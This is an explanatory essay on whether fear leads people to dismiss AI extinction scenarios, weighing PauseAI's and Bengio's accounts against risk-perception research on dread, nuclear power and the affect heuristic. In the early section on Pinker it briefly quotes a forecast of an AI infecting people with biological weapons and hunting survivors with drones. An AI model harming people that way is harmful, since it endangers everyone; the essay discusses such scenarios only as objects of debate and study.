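# Dread risk, the affect heuristic and disbelief in AI extinction

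## The claim that fear makes people reject AI extinction

The fear explanation is the claim that people reject AI extinction scenarios because the scenarios frighten them. It comes mostly from people who think advanced AI could kill everyone and want to know why so many listeners are unconcerned. Psychologists who study risk perception have reported what looks like the opposite effect, in which fear appears to make a hazard seem more dangerous. People usually rate the risk of hazards they dread well above what the death tolls would suggest, and nuclear power is the standard example.

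The argument over AI extinction reached a mass audience in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher leaving the AI company Anthropic, accused the leading laboratories of "gambling with our lives" in a post that drew over 110 million views. Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety research team at Anthropic, backed him and put the chance of human extinction within the next decade above 10%. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) pointed out that nobody would board a plane or take a drug at those odds.

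Many informed people still don't believe that AI will cause human extinction. The psychologist Steven Pinker expressed scepticism about such scenarios in a 2018 book and discussed them at length in November 2026 in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* Pinker (2026) quotes a forecast in which an AI infects almost everyone with biological weapons and sends drones after the survivors. He presents it alongside a comic song about nuclear war, under the heading "Really? Really?" Someone who accepts the fear explanation might read the joke as a sign of anxiety, while a sceptic would say that the scenario deserves ridicule.

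In the psychology of risk, a hazard is an activity, technology or event that can cause harm. Perceived risk is the number a person gives when asked how risky a hazard is, which may combine how likely the harm is, how bad it would be and how the person feels about the subject. Credence is narrower, covering only how probable a person thinks a stated event is. Someone who answers "5%" when asked how likely AI is to kill all humans this century has reported a credence. Affect is the feeling that something is good or bad, whether or not the person notices it. Examples include faint unease at the word "nuclear" and mild warmth towards a helpful chatbot. According to the fear explanation, fear lowers people's credence in AI extinction.

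### What its proponents say

The fullest statement of this claim comes from PauseAI, a group that campaigns for a pause in the development of the most powerful AI systems. PauseAI argues in *The difficult psychology of existential risk* that people cope with bad news through denial and compartmentalization, and that they are especially prone to denial when the news concerns their own death. In its account, a person who hears scientists warn of extinction needs to explain why they would do that. The person might conclude that the danger is real, which is scary, or instead that AI companies are hyping their products or that the worriers belong to a cult. PauseAI grants that the last two explanations fit some of the facts, since companies often lie and the worriers do talk in jargon, but holds that people choose them primarily for comfort.

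This explanation at least proposes a mechanism with testable steps, but it is hard to reconcile with two other things PauseAI says. One is that most people first respond to the subject with ridicule, denial and disbelief, and that fear tends to come only after they have thought about it for a good while. The other is that a superintelligent AI doesn't trigger the instinctive fears that heights or large animals with sharp teeth do. If the fear comes months after the disbelief, it is unlikely to be the cause. A defender could answer that people sense the fear coming and avoid the subject before they feel it. That may be true, but the explanation would then rely on an emotion that nobody has reported having, and it would need evidence other than the disbelief itself.

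Posts on the forums that host much of the debate over AI risk make the same claim with less theory. A. Nobody, a pseudonymous essayist on the Effective Altruism Forum, wrote an argument that AI will cause extinction, got a muted response, and concluded that readers were "rejecting the emotional consequences of the logic". The evidence was that they made jokes, avoided the topic, or said flatly that they had read it. People also respond this way to a long essay that hasn't persuaded them. A commenter on *Four mindset disagreements behind existential risk*, another post on the forum, makes the claim more carefully, limiting it to people whose own estimates ought to worry them. The commenter argues that anyone who gives middling probabilities to dangerous AI capabilities should face what follows, and should not "pretend the probability is negligible because it's scary".

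People on these forums sometimes post lists of biases, which vary in quality. *Cognitive biases contributing to AI x-risk* ("x-risk" is short for existential risk), drafted in 2018, focuses on biases that had replicated well, because many experiments on bias had not. Few of the people who attribute disbelief to fear apply a similar standard.

The most academic version of this explanation is in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, a preprint by Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) on how to campaign about AI. They rely on terror management theory, which holds that reminders of death make people defend their self-esteem and their view of the world, and so play down or reject whatever reminded them. They expect the public to notice a message as stark as "if anyone builds it, everyone dies" and then actively dismiss it. They also suggest that much of the population "may be constitutionally incapable"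 of engaging with the warning, and that existing AI safety campaigners are unusual in being able to.

Two things weaken this as support for the fear explanation. First, Trippenbach and colleagues also propose two barriers that don't involve fear. People underestimate exponential growth, so a scenario in which AI rapidly improves itself seems unrealistic to them, and they engage poorly with dangers unconnected to their own lives. The account doesn't provide a way to tell how much of the public's indifference each barrier causes. Second, it is mainly concerned with mobilization, meaning whether people pay attention and act. Someone who changes the channel when extinction comes up may still think it is as likely as they did before.

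Other writers attribute the same indifference to too little fear. In *Why Doesn't the Risk of AI Wiping Out Humanity Feel More Frightening?*, Wiggins (2026) asks readers to imagine a breakthrough that makes nuclear power cheap and abundant but carries a 10% chance of killing all human life within 50 years. He thinks most people would hold off on using it but stay calm about similar odds from AI, because "nuclear" brings bombs and meltdowns to mind, while AI feels like a handy tool.

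The blogger Alex Wennerberg (2026), in *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, attributes the disbelief to the way safety researchers talk. Wennerberg observes that they discuss the end of humanity in a clinical tone, with charts, when most people who believed such a thing would be beside themselves, so listeners doubt that they mean it. On this account the disbelief is a reasonable inference, or at least an ordinary one, since people usually judge an alarm partly by how alarmed the person raising it seems. Wiggins, Wennerberg and A. Nobody all lack data, and indifference is compatible with all three explanations.

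### Yoshua Bengio's account of himself

Better evidence would come from someone who used to dismiss the danger and can say why. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind current AI systems), is the natural person for proponents to cite, and PauseAI quotes him. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks*, a long 2023 reflection on his change of mind, he writes that human nature leads people to brush aside thoughts of the danger or to find comfort in reassuring arguments "rather than face the full horror of such possibilities".

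Taken alone, that sentence states the fear explanation, but in context much of the horror is about having helped create the danger. He writes that accepting the danger is hard because anyone in the field who does so must then doubt the worth of their work and their "own sense of value". Researchers want to see themselves as good people doing useful work, and it hurts to think that they may have contributed to something greatly destructive.

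Bengio does describe dread of the outcome. He says he thinks constantly about his 20-month-old grandchild, calls it "truly horrible" to entertain the possibilities, and admits that on some days he wishes he could brush them away. But he already took the danger seriously by then, and his dread accompanied that belief without dislodging it. If fear made people reject the danger, one would expect roughly the opposite from him.

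Bengio also had reasons for his earlier view. He had read a draft of Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible*, a 2019 book on keeping control of advanced AI, and understood its argument intellectually but had not absorbed emotionally what it meant for him. He thought human-level AI was decades to centuries away, and the systems in his laboratory were so incompetent that "it was difficult to feel a threat". When ChatGPT came out, he looked for its failures and found some, but within a month or two its command of language had impressed him. GPT-4 then showed progress on the deliberate reasoning he had thought was missing. By his own account, this new evidence changed his mind, and he moved his estimate for human-level AI to between 5 and 20 years, with 90% confidence.

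He has since judged himself more harshly. In an open letter of October 2026, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he says that he fell into motivated reasoning, "believing what I needed to believe" so that he could carry on with work he loved. He still describes ChatGPT as the turning point, but now says this was because the "cognitive dissonance became too much". The two accounts are compatible, because he could have had decent reasons for his view and also a motive not to examine them closely. The later account deserves some caution, since he is recalling his motives from years earlier in a letter that urges other researchers to quit their jobs. Even if it is accurate, the motive he describes is attachment to his work, and he never says in the letter that he disbelieved in extinction because it scared him.

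### Three motives that get run together

Bengio's case shows that "they reject it out of fear" can mean several things. It can mean fear of the outcome, the dread that everyone will die, including oneself and one's children. It can also mean a reaction to a threat to one's identity or career, which is mostly what Bengio describes, or fear of ridicule. Only fear of the outcome is the fear explanation proper. It matters which one a proponent means, because the three affect different people and don't all influence what people believe.

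Fear of the outcome should work on anyone who wants to go on living, a retired nurse as much as a machine-learning engineer. The threat to identity bears on people who have built something on AI being good: researchers, founders, investors. It can't explain why the nurse is unconvinced. It is also a bad fit for Pinker, whose reputation does not rest on building AI systems, though a determined critic could point out that he has been publicly committed to his scepticism since 2018. (Public commitments bind believers too.)

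Fear of ridicule works differently, because it first affects what people say. PauseAI quotes the AI researcher Jeff Clune: "It was almost dangerous from a career perspective to admit you were worried". The people Clune describes were worried but kept quiet. Where this is common, scepticism will look more widespread than it is. Over time, the silence can also make others more sceptical, since people are influenced by what others seem to think. A. Nobody lists this kind of influence among the reasons people dismiss the argument, since they assume that somebody famous would already have made it if it were right. But people can defer to apparent experts in this way without dreading extinction.

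### What the charge would establish

Saying that someone holds a belief out of fear attacks the belief without discussing its subject. Philosophers call this a debunking argument, which holds that a belief deserves less trust because its cause has nothing to do with whether it is true. *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments* (Kahane, 2011) gives the general form. The causal premise is that some factor explains why a person believes a proposition. The epistemic premise is that this factor is "off track", meaning that it does not track the truth. The conclusion is that the belief is unjustified. The simplest case is someone who decides what to believe by tossing a coin. In the fear explanation, the factor is fear and the proposition is that AI will not kill everyone.

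Thurow (2018) uses fear as an example in *Debunking and fully apt belief*. Jane believes that some police officers are innocent of murder, and Joe tells her that she believes it only because she is afraid of black people. Joe offers no evidence about the killing. His point is that Jane's fear would lead her to think the officers innocent even if they were guilty.

An argument like Joe's undercuts a belief without showing it to be false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Defeasible Reasoning* traces the distinction between undercutting and rebutting to the philosopher John Pollock. A rebutting consideration is a reason to believe the opposite, while an undercutting one is a reason to doubt that the evidence bears on the conclusion in the usual way. The epistemologist Matthew McGrath likewise says that rebutters count against the proposition itself and undercutters against its connection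 to its ground. Pollock's example, in *Justification and Defeat*, is an object that looks red. If I learn that a red light is shining on it, and that red lights can make things look red when they are not, I lose my reason for thinking it red, but it may still be red.

If someone proved that fear alone explains a sceptic's disbelief in AI extinction, the probability of extinction would still depend on the rest of the evidence. But the proof would change how much weight the sceptic's opinion deserves and whether the sceptic is entitled to keep it.

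Debunking a sceptic's disbelief in AI extinction takes more than finding some fear in its history. Kahane points out that every belief has some irrelevant causes. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had had more musical talent, but that is no reason to doubt the theory of relativity. A debunking argument works only if a cause that doesn't track the truth leaves no role for one that does. A sceptic who looked for objections because the prospect of extinction was upsetting may have found good ones, and may now disbelieve because of them. The debunking argument still works if fear also determined which objections the sceptic chose and how good they seemed.

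The same charge can be made against people who believe in AI extinction, as Kahane notes of debunking arguments in general. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* suggests that their belief comes from a general foreboding about the future combined with motivated reasoning. Some proponents of the charge concede the point, including Joep Meindertsma, who founded PauseAI, and Igor Ivanov, a psychotherapist who works with people in AI safety. Their *Psychology of AI doomers and AI optimists* discusses the optimists' coping mechanisms, but allows that optimists may have "strong and valid arguments" and that the authors' own side has delusions too, which are harder to see from within.

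Sceptics can reply more directly by citing the research on dread. People usually rate the hazards they dread as riskier, and few prospects are more dreadful than everyone dying. Fear should therefore make people more likely to believe in AI extinction, and those who still disbelieve must do so despite their fear.

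## How researchers measured dread and perceived risk

The research that sceptics can cite began in 1969, when the engineer Chauncey Starr asked how safe a technology has to be before society will accept it. He used accident statistics and economic data rather than surveys. He assumed that society had arrived by trial and error at a roughly optimal balance between the risks and benefits of each activity, so he could infer from these data which risks people were willing to take. *The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, reports his conclusion that acceptable risk seemed to rise with the cube of the benefit, which means that people would tolerate eight times the risk for twice the benefit. People also seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from voluntary activities, such as skiing, than from involuntary hazards, such as food preservatives, that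 brought the same benefit.

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein, psychologists working in Oregon, distrusted the assumptions behind this. People may put up with a risk because they don't know about it or can't avoid it. In 1978, with two colleagues, they published *How Safe Is Safe Enough?*, for which they asked 76 people to judge 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, vaccinations, handguns and nuclear power. The respondents were members of the Oregon League of Women Voters, a civic organization, and some members' husbands. The study started the psychometric paradigm, a research method in which people rate many hazards on numerical scales and researchers look for patterns in the ratings.

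### From a questionnaire to two factors

Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016), in *What makes risk acceptable?*, repeated the 1978 study with nearly the same wording. One group of respondents received the list of 30 hazards and was told to "consider the risk of dying as a consequence of this activity or technology". They ranked the hazards, gave the least risky one a score of 10, and scored the others relative to it, so a hazard with a score of 200 was judged 20 times as risky as the least risky one. A separate group scored the benefits in the same way and ignored the risks.

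In this research, "perceived risk" means the risk scores, which have no unit. A score of 64 for nuclear power only compares it with whatever that respondent thought safest, and is not a probability or a number of deaths. In the instructions, the researchers acknowledged that the task was "difficult, if not impossible", and compared it to voting on a law about nuclear power or handguns without having all the facts.

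Everyone then rated each hazard from 1 to 7 on nine scales. The first six covered whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether death comes at once or later, how well the people exposed understand the risk, how well scientists understand it, how far skill or care can prevent death, and whether the risk is new or old. The last three covered whether the hazard kills people one at a time or in large numbers, whether people dread it, and how likely a mishap is to be fatal.

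The dread question matters most for the argument over AI. Respondents had to say whether each hazard was one that people "can think about reasonably calmly" or one "that people have great dread for". They were describing how people in general react, not reporting their own fear, so someone who felt calm about nuclear power could still give it a 7.

In the replication, 75 people each rated 30 hazards on nine scales. Fox-Glassman and Weber averaged these 20,250 ratings across people, which gave 270 averages, one for each hazard on each scale. They then calculated the correlation between each pair of scales across the 30 hazards. A correlation runs from −1 to 1, where 1 means that two sets of numbers rise together perfectly and 0 means that they have no linear relation. Hazards with high dread ratings also tended to have high ratings for fatal outcomes (a correlation of 0.75) and for killing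 many people at once (0.68). Hazards rated as involuntary also tended to be rated as uncontrollable.

Nine scales give 36 such correlations. Factor analysis is a way to find a few underlying dimensions that would account for most of them. For example, pupils who do well in algebra tend to do well in geometry and physics, so a single dimension, something like mathematical ability, summarizes much of the pattern in their marks. The version used here is principal components analysis. Its first factor is the weighted sum of the nine scales that captures as much as possible of the variation among the hazards. The second factor is the weighted sum that captures as much as possible of the remaining variation, and it is uncorrelated with the first.

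A scale's loading on a factor is the correlation between the two. The sum of a factor's nine squared loadings, out of a possible 9, measures how much of the variation the factor captures. For the dread factor in the replication, the sum is 3.3, or 37% of the variation. Each hazard also gets a score on each factor, so a researcher can plot all the hazards on a graph with two factors as the axes.

Researchers choose the factors' names after the calculation produces the loadings. In 1978 Fischhoff and colleagues named their two factors "Technological Risk" and "Severity", which accounted for 59% and 21% of the variation. The later dread factor developed from Severity. The highest loading on Severity, 0.91, was for the chance that a mishap would be fatal. The dread scale loaded only 0.60 on Severity and slightly higher, 0.67, on Technological Risk.

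The version most people now cite comes from larger studies, including one in which 175 people rated 90 hazards on 18 characteristics. Slovic reviewed this work in *Perception of Risk*, published in *Science* in 1987. By then the dread factor was a set of correlated ratings of how dreaded, uncontrollable, catastrophic and fatal a hazard seems, and how far the people who bear the risk differ from those who benefit. The unknown-risk factor combined ratings of a hazard as new, unobservable, delayed in its effects, and poorly understood by both scientists and the people exposed. A dread risk is a hazard that scores high on the dread factor. That score can largely reflect beliefs that the hazard is lethal and hard to control, rather than feelings about it.

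Slovic and colleagues considered dread the most important factor. The higher a hazard scored on it, the higher its perceived risk, and the more people wanted the risk reduced and strictly regulated. The claim that dread makes things seem riskier is based on this correlation between hazards' positions on a map and their average risk scores.

### The case of nuclear power

Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein (1979), in *Rating the Risks*, compared how four groups ranked the 30 hazards. League members and college students both put nuclear power first. Members of the Active Club, a community service organization of business and professional people, put it eighth. The fourth group, 15 professional risk assessors, put it 20th.

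These groups' average ratings on the nine scales were quite similar, and nuclear power came at or near the undesirable extreme on all of them. The experts' risk scores, however, were unrelated to any of the nine scales and followed annual deaths so closely that the experts seem to have treated risk and deaths per year as the same thing. Laypeople's scores were only moderately related to deaths. The public and the experts therefore disagreed about the risk of nuclear power partly because they took the word "risk" to mean different things.

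X-rays, like nuclear power, expose people to radiation and can cause cancer, but laypeople in *Rating the Risks* considered them much less dreaded, less catastrophic and less risky. The same contrast appears in the average ratings that Fox-Glassman and Weber collected in 2013, shown here with those for motor vehicles.

| Scale, and what a rating of 7 means | Nuclear power | X-rays | Motor vehicles |
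|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntariness (7 = involuntary) | 5.08 | 3.86 | 3.04 |
| Immediacy (7 = delayed) | 4.39 | 5.74 | 2.23 |
| Known to those exposed (7 = not known) | 3.59 | 3.89 | 2.14 |
| Known to science (7 = not known) | 2.47 | 2.32 | 2.15 |
| Control (7 = controllable) | 2.19 | 3.52 | 4.41 |
| Newness (7 = old) | 3.73 | 4.90 | 5.70 |
| Deaths at once (7 = catastrophic) | 5.97 | 2.01 | 4.10 |
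| Dread (7 = great dread) | 5.28 | 2.49 | 2.56 |
| Severity (7 = certain to be fatal) | 5.71 | 3.19 | 4.68 |
| Perceived risk (least risky = 10) | 64 | 20 | 50 |

Participants rated nuclear power and X-rays almost the same on how well scientists understand them. The ratings differed most on whether the hazard can kill many people at once. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) suggests that the difference arises because nuclear power, unlike X-rays, had violent origins and is associated with nuclear weapons.

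League members and students both rated nuclear power the riskiest of 30 hazards, but they also estimated that it caused the fewest deaths. When the researchers asked for the number of deaths in an average year, League members' typical estimate for nuclear power was about 20, and the students' was about 27.

The researchers also asked how many times higher the toll would be if the next year were disastrous. Multiplying the two answers gives each person's estimate for a disastrous year. Almost 40% of respondents expected more than 10,000 deaths from nuclear power in such a year, and more than a quarter expected at least 100,000. The Reactor Safety Study, a US government assessment from 1975, had put the worst credible accident at 3,300 prompt deaths and the odds against an accident that bad in a given year at about 2,000,000 to 1, assuming 100 reactors.

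*Rating the Risks* concludes that the potential for disaster explains "much or all" of the gap between nuclear power's perceived risk and its usual death toll. Such a gap could arise without fear. Suppose someone expects 20 deaths in a normal year and 100,000 in a disastrous one, and thinks that one year in 100 will be disastrous. They would then expect an average of about 1,020 deaths a year, roughly 50 times the normal figure.

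But the same arithmetic doesn't make nuclear power riskier than cars, which at the time killed about 50,000 Americans a year. Nuclear power would match that toll only if a disaster killed 100,000 people every two years. Some respondents may have expected even larger disasters. Those who didn't must have been weighing something besides expected deaths, probably a feeling that deaths are worse when they come all at once.

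Risk analysts had modeled the social cost of an accident with *N* deaths as *N* raised to some power *a* greater than 1. If *a* is 1.2, one accident that kills 100,000 people counts as much as a million separate deaths. Slovic and colleagues doubted that any such formula was adequate. They cited the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island reactor in Pennsylvania, which killed nobody at the time and seemed likely to cause few if any later cancers, yet changed the whole nuclear industry. They proposed that people also treat an accident as information about what might go wrong next.

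The question about a disastrous year also measured only what respondents thought would happen if the next year were disastrous, not how likely they thought that was. Separate questionnaires came closer to measuring perceived likelihood among opponents of nuclear power. Slovic and colleagues report in *Facts vs. Fears* that these opponents thought a serious reactor accident was likely within their lifetimes and imagined that it could kill hundreds of thousands or even millions of people. So at least some of the people most alarmed by nuclear power also had unusual beliefs about what would happen.

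Ratings by the public were well above the official estimates, but it is hard to say how mistaken laypeople were, because the estimates were partly matters of judgement. Reviewers who assessed the Reactor Safety Study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission were "certain that the error bands are understated" but couldn't say by how much. The physicist John Holdren argued that a reactor is so complicated that the chance of a serious error in the safety analysis is far larger than the tiny accident probability the analysis produces.

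*Facts vs. Fears* also offers an explanation based on memory rather than dread. People often judge how common something is by how easily examples come to mind, a shortcut called the availability heuristic. In one study, students and League members estimated the number of deaths from 41 causes. They could broadly tell the common causes from the rare ones, but they judged homicides about as common as strokes, which killed about 11 times as many people. Their estimates resembled the coverage in two newspapers, which printed about three times as many articles on homicide as on deaths from disease. Reactor accidents also get heavy coverage and bring nuclear war to mind, so they may seem riskier partly because they are easy to picture.

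Ignorance of ordinary death tolls is a less promising explanation. Friedman (2014) had 3,000 people compare 100 life-threatening risks two at a time and found a correlation of 0.82 between perceived and actual mortality. Perceived mortality explained little about which risks people wanted the government to act on, while their judgements about the victims and about what government ought to do explained more.

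### Objections to the method

Averaging ratings across people makes the relationships look stronger than they are in individual answers. For example, each person's dread rating and risk score for a hazard might both combine a part that everyone shares with a random personal part that has four times as much variance. The correlation between dread and risk would then be only 0.2 in individual answers. Averaging over 76 people would nearly cancel out the personal parts, and the researchers would report a correlation of 0.95.

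Respondents disagreed a good deal. On a standard measure of agreement, where 0 means people's rankings have nothing in common and 1 means they are identical, perceived risk scored 0.50 in 1978 and 0.37 in 2013. The dread scale scored 0.28 in 2013. The Swedish psychologist Lennart Sjöberg raised this objection for years, and estimated that the standard scales explain only about a fifth of the variation in individuals' ratings of perceived risk. Fox-Glassman and Weber accept that using averages hides variation and probably exaggerates how consistent each person is.

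In 2007, Nicolás Bronfman and colleagues developed the distinction between explaining why some hazards get higher ratings than others and explaining why some people give higher ratings than others. Averaging ratings across people is a sensible way to compare hazards, and the dread factor works well for that purpose. But the result isn't enough to predict how fear affects a person. On average, people rate nuclear power higher than bicycles on both dread and risk. This doesn't imply that the people who dread nuclear power most will rate it as riskiest, let alone that frightening someone would raise their rating.

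Averages can also hide opposite patterns. The 1978 study found almost no relation between the perceived risks and benefits of the 30 hazards. Two other researchers, Tiemann and Tiemann, analysed individuals and found that some saw beneficial activities as safe while others saw them as risky. Averaging groups like these together could easily produce no overall relation.

Sjöberg also questioned whether dread causes perceived risk. People may dread nuclear power because they think it is dangerous, in which case their dread can't explain the perceived risk. Ratings collected at one sitting can't show which causes the other, or whether a belief in possible catastrophes causes both.

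Gregory and Mendelsohn (1993), in *Perceived Risk, Dread, and Benefits*, used the data set of 90 hazards to test which features predicted average dread and which predicted average perceived risk. They left out six hazards, such as warfare and terrorism, that no risk manager deals with, leaving 84. Threats to future generations raised both dread and perceived risk. Expected deaths raised perceived risk substantially but had almost no effect on dread. Other features being equal, a hazard one standard deviation higher in expected deaths was 0.37 standard deviations higher in perceived risk and 0.05 standard deviations higher in dread. The potential for catastrophe raised dread but not perceived risk.

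Expected deaths raised perceived risk but not dread. If dread were simply the result of perceived risk, they should have raised both. This counts against the simplest form of the objection, but not decisively, because expected deaths did predict dread when Gregory and Mendelsohn checked their scales by grouping the ratings and death estimates into three coarse levels. The coefficient was 0.23, against 0.62 for perceived risk. Their result also doesn't show that dread causes perceived risk. Showing that would take experiments that change how people feel about a hazard.

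Gregory and Mendelsohn also found that hazards that bring pleasure or economic gain got lower risk scores, even though the researchers had asked only about risk. They conclude that the scores are partly "net" ratings, with some of the benefit already subtracted. A low score for a popular technology might therefore reflect how much people like having it more than how dangerous they think it is.

The results also depend on which hazards the researchers include and what they ask about them. In Gregory and Mendelsohn's analysis, the potential for catastrophe strongly affected the perceived risk of technologies but did not affect that of products and activities. Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar pairs of hazards were, without supplying any scales, and got a different map from the one factor analysis produced for the same 18 hazards. People grouped homicide with war and terrorism,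 though its ratings on the scales were very different from theirs. In another study, people thought nuclear power and ordinary electric power were quite similar, perhaps only because both produce power.

Slovic and colleagues reply that the two main factors have reappeared with large, varied lists of hazards and among both laypeople and experts. Splitting nuclear power into reactor accidents, uranium mining and waste transport made little difference. But they concede that there is "no universal cognitive map" and that people look at hazards in several ways. The dread factor summarizes well how people answer a particular set of questions, but it would be a mistake to treat it as an emotion that researchers discovered.

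### Whether nuclear power is still dreaded

Fox-Glassman and Weber recruited their respondents online in August 2013, 35 years after the original study. The group was more varied than the League of Women Voters, though it also leaned liberal. Its ranking of the 30 hazards by perceived risk was close to the 1978 ranking (correlation 0.83). Handguns now came first with an average score of 77, nuclear power second with 64, and smoking and fire fighting tied for third with 56.

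In 2013, nuclear power was still the most extreme hazard on the dread factor, ahead of commercial aviation. It had the highest average ratings of the 30 hazards for dread and fatal consequences, and the lowest for control. In 1978 it had been an outlier on both factors, but by 2013 it ranked only tenth on the unknown-risk factor. Its rating for killing many people at once had also dropped by about half a point, which Fox-Glassman and Weber attribute partly to the passage of time since disasters like Chernobyl. That can't explain the change since 1978, because Chernobyl happened in 1986.

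The dread factor had changed somewhat and now included lack of control and, less strongly, involuntary exposure, as it had in Slovic's later work. Together the two factors accounted for about 60% of the variation in perceived risk across the hazards. Higher dread scores went with higher perceived risk, as before, but higher unknown-risk scores went with lower perceived risk, and the two effects were about the same size. People gave their highest risk ratings to hazards they understood well, such as handguns and smoking. These data don't support the assumption that a new technology will seem riskier merely because it is strange.

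A different analysis of the same answers makes dread look less important. In 1978, only the dread and severity scales correlated significantly with perceived risk. When Fox-Glassman and Weber entered all nine scales into one regression, which estimates the effect of each while holding the others constant, neither dread nor severity had a significant effect. Controllability did, and surprisingly, more controllable hazards got higher risk scores. Both results are weak evidence, because it is hard to separate the effects of nine overlapping scales with only 30 hazards. The dread scale still correlated strongly with perceived risk when taken alone.

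People had also become more willing to accept the risks on the list, judging the current level acceptable 66% of the time, compared with 40% in 1978. But the average dread rating across the 30 hazards barely changed, from 2.85 to 2.84. Many of the hazards had become safer between the two studies, and the two samples came from different populations. Only 33 people supplied the risk scores in 2013, so the changes in individual hazards' scores are rough estimates and less reliable than the stability of the overall ranking.

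## How liking or disliking a hazard changes judgments of its risk

Slovic and several collaborators later ran experiments meant to change how people feel about a hazard, though the feeling they studied was simpler than dread. They proposed that people use an affect heuristic, judging a thing's risks and benefits from their overall feeling about it. For example, someone asked how risky pesticides are could try to recall scientific findings on residues and poisonings, but it is quicker to notice that the word "pesticides" feels bad and answer "very risky".

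In *Rational Actors and Rational Fools*, Slovic (2000) asks readers to notice how quickly the words "treasure" and "hate" evoke feelings. In *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits*, Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues (2000) suggest that people's mental images of things carry positive and negative tags, and that people consult this pool of tags to make judgements. This shortcut should be most tempting when the question is hard or time is short. In *Affect, Risk, and Decision Making*, Slovic, Peters and colleagues (2005) call this quick reaction "risk as feelings" and contrast it with "risk as analysis", which relies on logic and evidence.

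### Affect compared with dread, fear and availability

A dread rating describes something like a hazard's reputation, whereas affect is the feeling of the person judging it. Affect can also be positive. The lowest dread rating means only calm, so the scale can't capture the positive feelings many people have about vaccines or solar power.

People feel fear at particular times, usually with an urge to get away. A shopper can dislike food preservatives for decades without ever fearing them, and the affect heuristic would still lead that shopper to rate them as risky.

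People who use the availability heuristic judge how common something is by how easily they recall examples of it. Someone may think heart attacks are common because three acquaintances have had one, whatever they feel about heart attacks. In practice, the effects of memory and feeling are hard to separate, because remembering deaths is upsetting and people remember upsetting things.

### Why risk and benefit ratings move in opposite directions

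Many studies after the 1978 one found that the more beneficial people think something is, the less risky they think it is. People tend to rate smoking, alcohol and food additives as high in risk and low in benefit, and vaccines, antibiotics and X-rays as low in risk and high in benefit. Yet actual risks and benefits should rise together, if they are related at all. People tend to ban or abandon a technology that is dangerous and useless, so most of the dangerous ones still in use should be useful.

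Alhakami and Slovic (1994), in *A psychological study of the inverse relationship*, tested the inverse relationship between perceived risk and perceived benefit with two measures and found it robust. It depended on a person's overall evaluation of the activity or technology. People who liked an activity tended to judge its risks low and its benefits high, and people who disliked it did the opposite.

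This was the first evidence for the affect heuristic, but it has other explanations. People might be giving the "net" ratings that Gregory and Mendelsohn described, which would require some thought but no particular feeling. Or people who have just called something risky might want to seem consistent when they rate its benefits.

Skagerlund, Forsblad and colleagues (2020), in *The Affect Heuristic and Risk Perception*, tested whether the negative correlation between risk and benefit ratings depends on the same person giving both. They analysed ratings of 64 activities by 575 Swedish adults aged 19 to 35. The correlation across activities was −0.85 when the same people rated both risks and benefits, and −0.86 when different groups rated each, so a wish to seem consistent can't be the main cause. Some of the correlation probably reflects accurate beliefs, because the activities ranged from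 taking ecstasy to reading a book, and reading a book is both safer and better for most people.

### Two experiments by Finucane and colleagues

Finucane and colleagues reasoned that people in a hurry would have less chance to analyse and would rely more on their feelings. If feelings produce the inverse relation between perceived risk and perceived benefit, time pressure should strengthen it. The researchers had 54 psychology students in Western Australia rate the risks and benefits of 23 items, such as cars and chemical plants, on 7-point scales. About half could take as long as they wanted. The others had a 5.2-second countdown for each item, after which the computer beeped until they answered.

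The inverse relation was stronger under time pressure. The correlation between a student's risk and benefit ratings averaged −0.45 with a time limit and −0.33 without one, but the difference only bordered on statistical significance. This calculation left out cigarettes and solar power because their ratings were extreme.

A second comparison tested, for each item separately, whether students who thought it more beneficial also thought it less risky. The correlation between perceived benefit and perceived risk averaged −0.37 under time pressure and −0.12 without it. For alcoholic drinks, the correlation was −0.71 under time pressure and 0.07 without it, and for nuclear power it was −0.30 and −0.07. The correlation was more strongly negative under time pressure for 19 of the 23 items.

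The time pressure didn't hurry people much. The time-pressure group averaged about 4.4 seconds for each risk rating, and the other group about 5.5. The figures for single items are also unreliable, because each item's correlation came from fewer than 30 students. The experiment gives modest support to the idea that the inverse relation comes from a quick reaction, since pressure should have made it harder to weigh harms against benefits carefully.

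The second experiment was designed to change how students felt about a technology. More than 210 students at the University of Oregon rated the risks and benefits of nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives on 10-point scales. They then read a short passage about each technology and rated it again. Each passage covered only risks or only benefits, and described them as high or low depending on the group.

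A student who read that nuclear power had a good safety record, for example, learned nothing about how useful it was. The affect heuristic still predicts that its benefits will seem greater, because the passage makes nuclear power more appealing overall. As predicted, average perceived risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61, and average perceived benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02.

Individual answers were much less consistent. The passage moved the rating it was about in the intended direction in only half of 657 attempts. When it did, the other rating moved as predicted in 45% of cases, stayed the same in 31% and moved the opposite way in 23%. When the passage didn't change the rating it was about, the other rating changed much less often and showed little tendency in either direction. The heuristic therefore describes a tendency that many of the students didn't follow.

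### A larger replication and a failed prediction

*Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* (Efendić, Chandrashekar and colleagues, 2022) repeated the second experiment with the original passages and 1,552 people, half recruited in the United States and half in the United Kingdom. Ratings of risk and benefit again moved in opposite directions overall. For each passage, the table shows the average change, on the 10-point scale, in the rating of whichever of the two the passage did not discuss.

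| What the passage said | Rating it did not discuss | Predicted change | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risks are high | Benefit | Down | −1.01 |
| Risks are low | Benefit | Up | +0.74 |
| Benefits are high | Risk | Down | −0.62 |
| Benefits are low | Risk | Up | −0.14 |

Three of the four predictions held. The exception was that the low-benefit passages did not raise perceived risk, although they lowered perceived benefit. In the original study, the only two results that went against the predictions also came from low-benefit passages, about nuclear power and food preservatives.

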